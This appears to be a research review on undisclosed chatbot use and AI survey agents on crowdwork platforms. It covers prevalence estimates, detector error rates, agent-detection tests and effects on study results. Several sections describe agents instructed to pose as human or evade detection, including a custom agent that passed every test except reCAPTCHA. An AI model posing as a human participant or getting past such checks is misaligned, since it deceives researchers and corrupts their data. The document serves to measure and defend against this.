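The simplest method is to ask workers, as Xu and Malkin did at the end of their survey, promising that the answer would not affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific said they had not used AI, including the five whom the paste rules had flagged. On MTurk, 19 of the 49 people in the version that allowed pasting said they had, but the paste rules had already flagged 17 of them, so the question identified only two more. Some of those who said yes may have been clicking at random, but a requester would probably want to discard such answers anyway.

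Sehgal and colleagues tested whether embarrassment or fear leads people to conceal their AI use. They asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half see a list that also includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people for whom it is true. That estimate was 14.2%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 11.3% found by asking directly.

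Despite that result, the chat histories suggest that some people don't answer the direct question honestly. Among the 408 workers whose histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, 68% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the survey respondents were also weekly users, so if they behaved like the people who shared their histories, around 43% of all respondents should have said yes. The two groups may differ, and people may forget a single question they asked a chatbot two years ago or not regard it as help, but it seems safer to treat self-reports as a minimum.

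### When most flags are wrong

Even a good detector can flag more human-written answers than model-written ones if few workers use models. Suppose a requester checks 10,000 answers with a detector that catches 90% of model-written answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 200 of the answers are model-written, the detector would flag about 180 of them, along with about 196 human-written answers.

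| Share of answers that are model-written | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,150 | 130 | 96% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but when only 1% of the answers are model-written, it wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 human answers (2%) and catches only 90 model-written ones. Both shares are plausible. The 2023 summarization studies estimated about 35%, and Sehgal and colleagues found assistance in 1% of the submissions they examined. A requester who knows the detector's error rates precisely can still recover the overall share with the correction formula from the 2023 studies, but can't use it to decide which of the 288 flagged people to reject.

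For the same reason, a claim about precision means little unless we know what share of the test answers came from model users. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Prolific's tool for open-ended answers, which looks at more than 15 behaviors such as pasting and tab switching, has a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If both figures come from the same test, that share must have been about 30% or more. In a study where the true share was 1%, at most about 63% of the tool's flags would be correct, even if it caught every case. NORC's figure of 99% also depends on the share in its test.

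Combining signs can help a great deal, and WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends using several indicators rather than one. If a requester added a second detector with the same error rates and acted only when both flagged an answer, the pair would still catch 81% of model-written answers. If models wrote 1% of all answers, 95% of those flagged by both detectors would be model-written. These figures assume that the detectors make mistakes independently. Paste logs and tab switches do not, because a person who drafts their own answers in another window triggers both.

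Wrongly flagging an answer as model-written has consequences for the worker. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) used both a commercial detector and manual reading on two Prolific surveys. It warns that the detector gives probabilities, not definite classifications.

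Most requesters seem to miss AI assistance, or choose not to act on it. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. The researchers could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI for 60 of the assisted submissions that had received a payment decision, and requesters approved all 60.

### Survey agents

When an agent completes the whole survey, there may be no copying, no tab switching and no person to ask. Standard attention checks also offer little protection. An agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of these checks in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025).

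Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, describes a test in which the company ran five agents 25 times each through a survey with seven kinds of check. Four were commercial agents, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. The company also recruited 125 people with high approval ratings, though the count Gordon gave the news site Retraction Watch includes only 124 of them.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
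|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own check for agents | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA, an automated score of how human a visitor seems | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions whose honest answer is "I don't know" | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

Prolific tested its own tool, and the perfect score doesn't show that the tool is error-free. With no errors among 124 people, the true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of respondents were agents, only about 30% of flags would be correct. The 125 agent runs came from five agents, so they are weak evidence of how well the tool detects others. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that external researchers can't verify the results because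 Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

Xu and Malkin ran each of their three browser agents ten times with each of three prompts on each of three versions of the drone survey. The agents completed the survey in only 63 of 270 runs. Gemini refused all 90 times, after identifying from the consent form that the survey required authentic human answers. Claude refused in all 30 runs of the version that asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30 runs on that version, but each time chose the option for participants who could not guarantee they would avoid AI. On the basic survey, telling the agents to avoid detection reduced Claude's completions from five in ten to three, and Perplexity's from ten to two.

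The agents also identified themselves as AI in 61 of the 63 completed surveys, although twice they named ChatGPT instead of themselves. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the paste rules would catch it. Claude's agent entered text without any paste or keyboard events, which is suspicious when the log contains mouse movements. In six of its 35 completed surveys, Claude's agent filled in the optional comment box, sometimes to say that an AI had completed the survey. Most people skipped the box or answered briefly.

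Whether an agent admits to being an AI depends on the agent and its instructions. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents 40 times each, with instructions to identify as human. Only one regularly admitted AI use, in 40% of its runs. Paste logs caught two of the nine agents in every run and never caught the other seven. One form of hidden instruction caught five agents in every run and never caught the other four, while the five other forms caught almost nothing. reCAPTCHA caught two agents in every run, but caught most of the others rarely or never. Rilla and colleagues used a more lenient cutoff than Prolific did, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests.

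No single check caught all nine agents. They differed most clearly from 3,242 human participants in the content of their open-ended answers. But this comparison used group averages, and a large average difference does not guarantee that a requester can identify an individual agent. Wang and colleagues directly measured how well detectors identify individual agents, using agents that imitated real respondents. When detectors were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of people, the best existing text detectors caught only 12% of the agents on average.

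The researchers detected more agents by looking at how each respondent filled in the whole survey. Agents' answers varied less in length and were rarely the one or two words that people often give. Agents also completed more of the optional questions. In one survey about mental health at work, agents typically answered ten open-ended questions, while people typically answered two. The researchers scored respondents on these patterns, using only five answer sets from known humans for comparison. The score detected 28% of agents at the same false-positive rate. If 1% of respondents were agents, about 19 of every 20 respondents it flagged would be human.

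## How common is undisclosed model use in 2025 and 2026?

Estimates published in 2025 and 2026 range from 1% to 84%, largely because researchers counted different things. Some counted workers who had ever used a model on a study, others counted submissions produced with help from a model, and others looked for survey agents. Rates also differ greatly by platform. On Prolific, ChatGPT seems to contribute to about 1% of submissions across all kinds of study, and the share is probably several times higher in surveys that ask for written answers. The share on MTurk was far higher still.

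The 1% comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed about 800 Prolific workers for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34% said they had used a model on open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin used paste records and self-reports. Asher, Gold and colleagues used pasting and keystroke counts in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited one platform for a 2026 letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

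In two larger comparisons, researchers looked for AI agents answering surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, 2026). Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested seven platforms (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026).

| Source | Date | Platform | Task | Unit | Method | Estimate |
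|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Dec 2022 to Feb 2026 | Prolific | All kinds of study | Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | Donated chat histories | 1.00% |
| Same | Same | Prolific | All kinds of study | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever done it | Donated chat histories | 68.4% |
| Same | July 2026 | Prolific | Any past study | Workers who had ever done it | Direct question | 11.3% |
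| Same | July 2026 | Prolific | Any past study | Workers who had ever done it | List experiment | 14.2% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Published 2025 | Prolific | Open-ended questions | Workers who had ever done it | Self-report | 34% |
| Asher, Gold and colleagues | May to July 2025 | Prolific | Three studies with written answers | Participants | Pasting and keystrokes | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July to Aug 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute drone survey | Participants | Pasting and self-report | 8% |
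| Same | July to Aug 2025 | MTurk | Same survey | Participants | Pasting and self-report | 83.7% |
| Westwood and Frederick | Published 2026 | One platform | Survey | Responses | Typing speed and pasting | 4.4% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Published 2026 | MTurk | Survey | Respondents flagged as agents | Automated check of the browser | 11% to 16% |
| Same | Published 2026 | Nine others | Same survey | Respondents flagged as agents | Automated check of the browser | At most 1% |
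| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Published 2026 | Prolific | Survey | Respondents failing any of five agent tests | Typing, hidden instructions and others | 6.0% |
| Same | Published 2026 | MTurk | Same survey | Respondents failing any of five agent tests | Same | 41.0% |

### What the chat histories contain

Sehgal and colleagues had the most direct evidence, because they could read what workers asked ChatGPT while a study was open. They started with ChatGPT histories that Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had donated to an unrelated project in the winter of 2026. Workers qualified for that project if they had completed more than ten studies and used ChatGPT at least once a week. Of the 2,884 who qualified, 767 donated.

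In July and August 2026 the researchers invited those 767 to upload the file in which Prolific lists a worker's past submissions, with start and finish times. The invitation did not mention that they were chosen because of their earlier donation. Of those invited, 425 sent a file, and 408 of them had usable submissions.

They then looked for ChatGPT messages sent between the start and the end of each submission. They left out submissions that lasted more than two hours, since a worker who keeps a study open that long may well use ChatGPT for something else. That left 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Workers sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of these submissions, or 1.76%.

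A message sent to ChatGPT during a study may be unrelated to it, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each exchange along with the study's title and judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for. They did not count cases where ChatGPT only polished an answer whose substance the worker had already written. By this standard, ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval: 0.72% to 1.32%). In 55.1% of these, it had helped with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference.

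Yet 68.4% of the same workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once. Both figures can be true because these workers had completed about 1,750 studies each on average. Someone who uses a chatbot in one of every 1,000 submissions has about an 83% chance of having done so at least once after 1,750 studies. A high share of experienced workers can therefore be expected to have used a model at least once, even if nearly all of their submissions are their own.

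Use was also uneven. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 217 each, while the other 387 users averaged between six and seven. Excluding those 21 workers lowers the share of all submissions that were assisted from 1.00% to 0.40%. The published figures imply that even these heavy users, taken together, used ChatGPT in only about 5.5% of their submissions.

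### How far to trust the 1%

A model classified the submissions, but its errors can have only a limited effect on the estimate. Workers sent ChatGPT messages during only 1.76% of submissions, so the share assisted by ChatGPT in these records can't be higher than that. In a random sample of 100 of those submissions, the model's classification matched the lead author's in 88. If the 12% disagreement rate held for all of them, and every disagreement was a model error in the same direction, the true share would be about 0.8% or 1.2%. The lead author was the only human annotator, so nobody checked how often a second reader would have agreed.

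A more serious gap is that the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories. About three quarters of the 408 workers said they used another chatbot, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month. If workers used those chatbots during studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and always in different submissions, the share would double to 2%. The histories presumably also lack conversations that workers had deleted.

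Other features of the sample push the estimate up. Sehgal and colleagues included only weekly ChatGPT users, who have more opportunity to use it on Prolific than people who rarely open it. They also counted help whether or not the study allowed it, so some of the 7,100 submissions may have broken no rules. They don't claim to know whether the 1% is too high or too low for Prolific as a whole.

It is harder to judge what kind of worker agrees to donate. The 425 people who uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not, which is somewhat reassuring. But all 767 had already been willing to share their chats, and nearly three in four of the workers who qualified for the original project had not donated theirs. Workers who had pasted many survey questions into ChatGPT had a good reason not to share their chats with researchers who recruit on Prolific.

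The 1% is also an average over very different studies. The total includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, often before they reached much that a chatbot could help with. The records average fewer than six observed submissions per study, which is too few to show much about how the rate varies between studies. A requester can't assume that a particular survey has a rate of 1%.

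### What workers report

Surveys of workers avoid the problem of donated histories but depend on honest answers. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers on July 28, 2026, without selecting them for using AI. The direct question put undisclosed use at 11.3%, and the list experiment put it at 14.2%.

In the list experiment, respondents reported only how many statements on a list were true. One list had three harmless statements about the respondent's most recent study: that it asked mainly about opinions, that it included audio or video, and that it concerned politics or current events. Half of the respondents also saw a fourth statement, that they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Suppose people who see three statements report that 1.20 are true on average, and people who see four report 1.34. Because the lists were assigned at random, the extra 0.14 should come from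 the AI statement. That means about 14% of people have used AI to help complete a study, though nobody can tell which ones.

Sehgal and colleagues used two such lists to get more information from each person. Every respondent answered both lists but saw the AI statement in only one, so those who saw it in the first list served as the comparison group for the second. The two differences averaged 14.2%.

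The method protects a respondent only if at least one statement is false for them, because anyone who answers "four" out of four has revealed that they agree with every statement. The researchers therefore mixed statements that many people would accept with others that few would, and only about 1% of respondents answered "four".

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3% for the direct question. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, but workers could still have concealed a good deal of AI use. If 18% of workers had really used AI, for example, more than a third would have denied it when asked directly.

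Zhang, Xu and Alvero's 34% is about three times the share who said yes to the direct question. Their survey is older, so growth in use over time can't explain why their figure is higher, but the wording might. They asked how often people used a model for open-ended questions, and according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter of respondents said sometimes and fewer than 10% said very frequently. Choosing "sometimes" is probably easier than answering yes to a question about using AI to "help complete" a study, which could sound like letting the AI do the work. Neither figure measures the share of submissions affected, because a worker who used a model once counts as much as one who uses it every day.

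### Surveys that ask for writing

In surveys with open-ended questions, the estimates for Prolific are several times higher than 1%, though some rest on very few people. Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true share from about 2% to 19%. In the ten-minute version of the same survey, they flagged only one person out of 50. The combined share for the two versions is 5%, close to Westwood and Frederick's 4.4%. Asher, Gold and colleagues put the share at about 9% in a much larger sample of 928 people.

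The type of task explains part of the gap. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin rates tasks with a lot of writing as the highest risk. The 1% figure covers all kinds of tasks on Prolific, including studies that require no writing. About 4,080 of the assisted submissions (57.5%) involved free-form answers. Nobody has reported how many of the 712,930 submissions contained a free-form question, but if one in five did, ChatGPT helped with written answers in about 2.9% of those. If other chatbots accounted for as many more, the share would be nearly 6%, well within the range of estimates from individual surveys.

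The studies also define model use differently. Xu and Malkin count using a model only to fix grammar, because they can't distinguish it from having a model write the whole answer, but Sehgal and colleagues exclude it. Counts based on keystroke and paste records also include people who wrote an answer elsewhere without a model. These differences all tend to raise the estimates from individual surveys, so the figures of 1% of all submissions and 5% to 9% of people in surveys that require writing may not conflict much.

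Some much higher figures deserve less weight. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, by Rilla, Werner and colleagues, describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The paper refers to this as "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". Some of the answers were obviously a model's, but the researchers don't give a count. They offer the case as an illustration, not as an estimate of prevalence.

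Xu and Malkin also cite Zhang, Katoh and Pei's estimate that models wrote roughly 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys after ChatGPT's release. The estimate is based on how closely answers resemble model output, so it could also count answers from people who wrote the most obvious response themselves.

### Two very different figures for MTurk

Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific, with the same 98% approval filter. They flagged 41 of 49 people on MTurk and four of 50 on Prolific. Small samples can't explain a difference that large. If the 49 on MTurk were all different people, the margin of error for the share flagged there would run from about 70% to 93%.

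The 49 participants may not have been 49 different people. Twenty of them had IP addresses that matched another participant's in the first three of the four numbers, which usually means the connections belong to the same network. No one on Prolific had such a match. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordinated participation, though separate people using the same location-masking service, such as a VPN, could produce a similar pattern. If one person was running several accounts, the 83.7% is better read as a share of submissions than of workers. This makes little difference to a requester, because most of the answers are suspect either way.

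Gordon and colleagues flagged only 11% to 16% of their MTurk respondents, but their main check inspects the browser for signs that software is operating it. A person who opens the survey in an ordinary browser, pastes a question into ChatGPT and pastes back the reply would pass this check. Xu and Malkin designed their rules to detect that behavior, and they don't believe that any of their participants used an agent. In principle, both figures could be right if most MTurk workers get help from a chatbot and software operates a smaller group of accounts.

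That software may not have involved language models either. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses had low consistency, comprehension and honesty. When his team ran three AI chatbots on the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore looked more like the work of simple scripts, which have troubled online surveys for decades. If so, even 11% to 16% would overstate how common survey agents driven by language models are.

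Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a figure between these two because their tests can catch both kinds of behavior. They counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests. One tracked typing and pasting, two used hidden instructions, one required a task that a model can do but people generally can't, and the last was reCAPTCHA. Of 100 MTurk respondents recruited through CloudResearch, 41 failed, and typing and pasting alone accounted for 37 of them. The researchers point out that people who look up answers or paste text could also fail.

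They also gave the survey in person to 211 people they knew to be human, which gave a false-positive rate of 2.4%. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed, which was not significantly different from the in-person group. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged online workers at the same 2.4%, the correction formula from the 2023 studies would put the share of agents on Prolific at 3.7%. But online workers have more opportunity to look things up than people sitting near a research assistant, so the real share could easily be lower.

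Rates on the other platforms fell in between, at 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint, 14.3% on Clickworker and 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel. Most of these samples had only about 100 people, so the exact order is uncertain.

In all three comparisons, the rate was higher on MTurk than on Prolific. It was about seven times as high in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' data and at least ten times as high in the other two. This agreement is more convincing than any single percentage, especially because the three teams used different tests. The MTurk figures are useful for judging data collected there, but the gap between the platforms is a reason not to apply one platform's rate to another.

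### The dispute over the size of the problem

The public argument has mostly been about survey agents. After Westwood described one in 2025, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) warned in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might already be taking part in reaction-time experiments. They had given 39 people on Prolific an attention test that records how fast participants respond to a target, and several sets of reaction times looked more like random draws from a bell curve than like human performance. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues have since accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but they still consider such experiments vulnerable.

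Westwood and Frederick's letter, also a response to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, has a title that calls AI contamination "real and substantial". Sehgal and colleagues report that the letter uses a rate of 4.4%. According to Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick looked at typing speed and pasting on a single platform. Those signs can show that text wasn't typed in the usual way, but they don't distinguish an AI agent from a person using a chatbot.

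Rothschild and colleagues mainly argue that Westwood and Frederick treat people who get help from a model and agents that operate inside a platform as one problem. They add that the letter doesn't include the questionnaire or explain how the sample was recruited and analyzed, so nobody can tell whether the reported rate reflects AI use or the method. They also see no sign that Westwood and Frederick took the usual steps to discourage model use before measuring it, and conclude that the reported rate is probably higher than a typical researcher would get.

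The complaint about missing details seems right, and it is serious for a claim based on a single audit. The argument about the usual steps is weaker. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, requesters paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions that they approved or rejected, including those known to break a ban on AI. Many researchers may not have the safeguards that Rothschild and colleagues regard as routine, and a rate measured without safeguards is the relevant one for them.

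Both sides have withheld something that others would need to check their work. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Westwood did not release the code for his agent. Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot access the Prolific tool that Gordon and colleagues' agent counts depend on. He told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to work on their study.

The people who consider the threat exaggerated have ties to Prolific, a company that benefits if researchers agree with them. Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, and David Rothschild, who used to advise it, co-wrote both the ten-platform comparison and the reply to Westwood. Prolific paid for the comparison, and a second employee co-wrote it, but the academic authors told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), has since argued on cost for platforms like his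 own. He writes that, at a strict quality threshold, a good respondent costs $8.26 on platforms that manage their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to many panels.

These interests are a reason to look for independent confirmation, and some exists. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues all work at universities, made their data public, and could not distinguish the failure rate on Prolific from the rate among people they tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues also report no competing interests, and conclude that AI assistance is not currently an existential threat to online research.

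The two sides also agree more about assisted answers than their exchange suggests. Gordon and Rothschild co-wrote the 2023 Prolific study that estimated model use at about a third on a summarization task. In their ten-platform comparison, they again found signs of model use, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions. They disagree with Westwood mainly about whether agents have entered the platforms in significant numbers, and so far the evidence supports Gordon and Rothschild's position for Prolific and most of its competitors.

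### Is it becoming more common?

Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in assistance between December 2022 and February 2026, although chatbots improved greatly over that period. Their study provides little evidence about agents, because it followed people who consult ChatGPT in conversation and its records end only four months after Perplexity opened its browser agent to the public. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

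For now, cost may be limiting use of the most capable agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked an expert who knew all of their tests to build an agent that could evade them, excluding reCAPTCHA. After repeated refinement, the agent evaded those tests every time. But it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight. Each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1, so anyone using the agent to make money would lose more than $5 each time.

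That protection lasts only as long as such an agent costs more to run than the survey pays, and cheaper methods already work some of the time. When a person helped OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, through the same survey, the tests missed the agent in a third of the runs. The researchers suspect that a flaw in the survey's design contributed. Even so, a worker could get an agent past the tests by helping it with the difficult questions, without paying for a custom-built agent.

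## What does undisclosed model use do to research data?

The damage depends on how many answers a model shaped and how much those answers differ from what the workers would have given unaided. A model may write a better summary than the worker would have, but that summary is no use to a researcher studying how people summarize.

### What changes in the answers

In the 2023 summarization study on Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labeled as model-written kept more of the abstract's essential information than the others, but they were also more alike, a loss of variety that researchers call homogenization. Veselovsky and colleagues counted how many keywords carrying the essential information appeared in each summary, a measure that had closely tracked human ratings of quality in the original 2019 study. Summaries labeled as model-written kept 40.1% of the keywords, and those labeled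 as human kept 31.2%. Summaries labeled as model-written also scored 45.6% for similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for those labeled as human.

Part of the similarity may come from how the researchers grouped the summaries. The classifier had learned to recognize typical ChatGPT summaries, so the ones it picked out would tend to resemble one another. The keyword result is more reliable because it also held when the researchers grouped the summaries by what workers admitted or by signs such as leftover text from ChatGPT's interface.

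Zhang, Xu and Alvero avoided this problem by using texts whose origin they knew. They compared human answers to open-ended questions from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers generated by a model. The model's answers were more homogeneous and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. Such answers could therefore lead a researcher who studies prejudice to underestimate both how hostile people are and how much they differ. But workers use different chatbots, phrase their requests differently and edit the replies, so their assisted answers may vary more than those researchers generate.

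In a survey about drones, Xu and Malkin asked paid workers how operators should handle people's data. The median answer from suspected model users had 31 words and mentioned four themes, while the median answer from everyone else had 12 words and one theme. Yet the suspected model users' answers were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 on a scale where 1 means identical. About 30% of the other participants wanted their data deleted, compared with 11% of suspected model users.

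The difference in length can distort a study even when few workers use a model. If 10 of 100 workers use a model and mention four themes each, while the other 90 mention one each, the model users supply 40 of the 130 mentions, or 31%. A researcher who ranks privacy concerns by how often they come up would then give the model users about three times the weight that their share of the sample warrants.

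### Model use or carelessness?

Xu and Malkin's comparison can't show that a model caused these differences. They could only suspect model use, and most of the workers they suspected came from MTurk, where careless answers were common long before chatbots. If one person ran several of these workers' accounts, that would also make the answers more alike.

Answers to the multiple-choice questions suggest that carelessness explains much of the difference between suspected model users and other workers. Suspected model users gave significantly different answers to six of the nine opinion and experience questions. They were more likely to say that they had operated a drone or seen a delivery drone, and more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms or with operators combining data from several encounters. They were less likely to support strict data rules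 in public or private spaces. If most people have little experience with drones and dislike being filmed in their bedrooms, random clicking would shift the results in all of these directions. Suspected model users also scored lower on the comprehension question, which chatbots answer easily, and this too suggests carelessness.

Asher, Gold and colleagues found a similar mixture on Prolific. The roughly 9% of participants whose text came from elsewhere outperformed the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of scores from their average). But on questionnaire scales, their answers to related questions were less consistent. A worker who uses a chatbot to help with the writing and answers the rating questions carelessly would produce this pattern.

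When a model also answers the rating questions, the error can go in the opposite direction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined survey respondents simulated entirely by language models and found that their answers were too coherent and varied too little. The excess coherence inflates Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely answers to related questions agree, so a poor questionnaire can look reliable. The narrow spread can also inflate effect sizes, which researchers often express in standard deviations. A difference of 0.4 points is an effect of 0.40 if the standard deviation is 1 point, but 0.50 if it is 0.8. Researchers who plan a study from such data would recruit too few people.

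Inconsistent ratings are therefore no proof that a worker used a model, and neither are very consistent ones.

### How far an average moves

Suppose that a share *p* of the answers comes from a model and the rest from people. The average that the researcher measures is

measured mean = (1 − *p*) × human mean + *p* × model mean

and rearranging gives

measured mean = human mean + *p* × (model mean − human mean)

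The second term is the error. With Asher and colleagues' figures, 9% of participants scoring 1.5 standard deviations too high would raise the average by 0.09 × 1.5, or about 0.14 standard deviations. If the model's answers have the same average as the human ones, the error is zero, however many workers use the model.

Undisclosed model use can easily distort tests of knowledge. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, points out that people can now answer health surveys very accurately with a chatbot's help. If half of a population knows how a disease spreads, and 10% of respondents use a model that is right 95% of the time, the survey will put the share who know at 54.5%. A health agency might wrongly attribute the extra 4.5 points to its latest campaign.

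Zhang, Walatka and colleagues measured a shift of this kind when they compared survey platforms. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among in-person respondents. After they removed everyone who failed a test for AI, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

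The formula implies that if 41% of the respondents moved the average by 1.11 points, their ratings averaged about 2.7 points higher than those of the respondents who remained. But the topic made a shift unusually likely, because people who use AI on surveys probably do consider it more acceptable. Some of the removed ratings may therefore have been sincere human opinions.

An accurate overall average doesn't guarantee accurate comparisons between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through an example in which a model's errors depend on a respondent's political affiliation. Let *Z* be 1 for one party and 0 for the other, with half of the respondents in each, and let the model's answers be too high by δ/2 for the first party and too low by δ/2 for the second. The errors cancel in the overall average. In a regression of the answers on *Z*, however, the estimated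 gap between the parties is off by

Cov(*Z*, error) / Var(*Z*) = (δ/4) / (1/4) = δ

Suppose a model supplies every answer, overstating one party's donations by $5 and understating the other's by $5. The average donation is correct, but the gap between the parties is wrong by $10. If the model supplied 10% of the answers in each party, the gap would be wrong by $1.

### Why experiments can err in either direction

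An experiment compares people who receive some treatment with people who don't. If the same share *p* of answers in both groups comes from a model, then

measured effect = (1 − *p*) × human effect + *p* × model effect

where the model effect is the difference that the treatment makes to the model's answers. Take a treatment that raises people's scores by 0.40 standard deviations and does nothing to the model's. At *p* = 10%, the measured effect is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0, or 0.36. Sehgal and colleagues cite the same drop, from 0.40 to 0.36, from Asher and colleagues' simulation.

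A drop of that size makes a study noticeably more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 100 people in each group. An effect of 0.36 requires about 123, or 23% more. Asher and colleagues put the increase slightly higher, at up to 30%, perhaps because assisted answers also add noise.

A model effect of zero is plausible when a worker reads the treatment but pastes only the final question into a chatbot, because nothing about the treatment reaches the model. A survey agent processes the whole study, so its answers can depend on the treatment. Suppose the agents' answers differ by 1.5 standard deviations between the two groups. The measured effect is then 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51 instead of the true 0.40. Even if the treatment has no effect on people, the experiment will show an effect of 0.15.

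Westwood tested whether a model can guess a researcher's hypothesis. He gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike against a democracy, and asked it to guess the study's purpose. The agent was right in 84.7% of trials when the target was a democracy and in 96.3% when the target was not. He concludes that such an agent can produce data that falsely confirm a researcher's hypothesis.

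Correctly guessing the hypothesis isn't enough to produce that bias, though. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, human participants correctly inferred the hypotheses of an economic game, a study of moral judgments and an intervention on attitudes toward groups, but did not appear to change their answers to suit them. A model might, but showing this would require a change in its answers. In a famous experiment, such a change could also come from the model's training data. Rilla, Werner and colleagues note that models may respond differently to experimental conditions because of patterns in that data, which for a classic study could include the published result. A new experiment with an unfamiliar hypothesis would better test whether models change their answers to suit the hypothesis they infer.

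#### When one group uses models more

The formula for an experiment assumes equal use of models in both groups, but the treatment itself can break that assumption. For example, the treatment group might read a long article before writing an answer, while the control group reads a short one. If 15% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group use a model, and assisted answers score one standard deviation higher, the experiment will show an effect of 0.10 standard deviations even if the longer article makes no difference to anyone. Random assignment does not prevent this, because workers decide to use a model after they have been assigned to a group. The scenario is realistic, since Sehgal and colleagues recorded more assistance in longer studies. Excluding suspected users afterwards only partly solves the problem, because it would remove more workers of one kind from the treatment group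 than from the control group.

People can also behave differently because they expect models to be present. Rilla, Werner and colleagues give the example of a participant in a strategic game who suspects that the other player is a language model and becomes less trusting or cooperative. Such suspicion would change the results even if every answer came from a person (*p* = 0).

#### How large the errors are in practice

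A small *p* limits most of these errors. At the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found across all kinds of study on Prolific, a true effect of 0.40 would measure 0.396 if the model's answers showed no effect, a change far too small to detect in an ordinary experiment. Low rates of model use do much harm only when the model's answers are very different from human ones. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick that 4.4% model use would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. By the formulas here, this requires a difference of about 52 points between the model's result and the human one.

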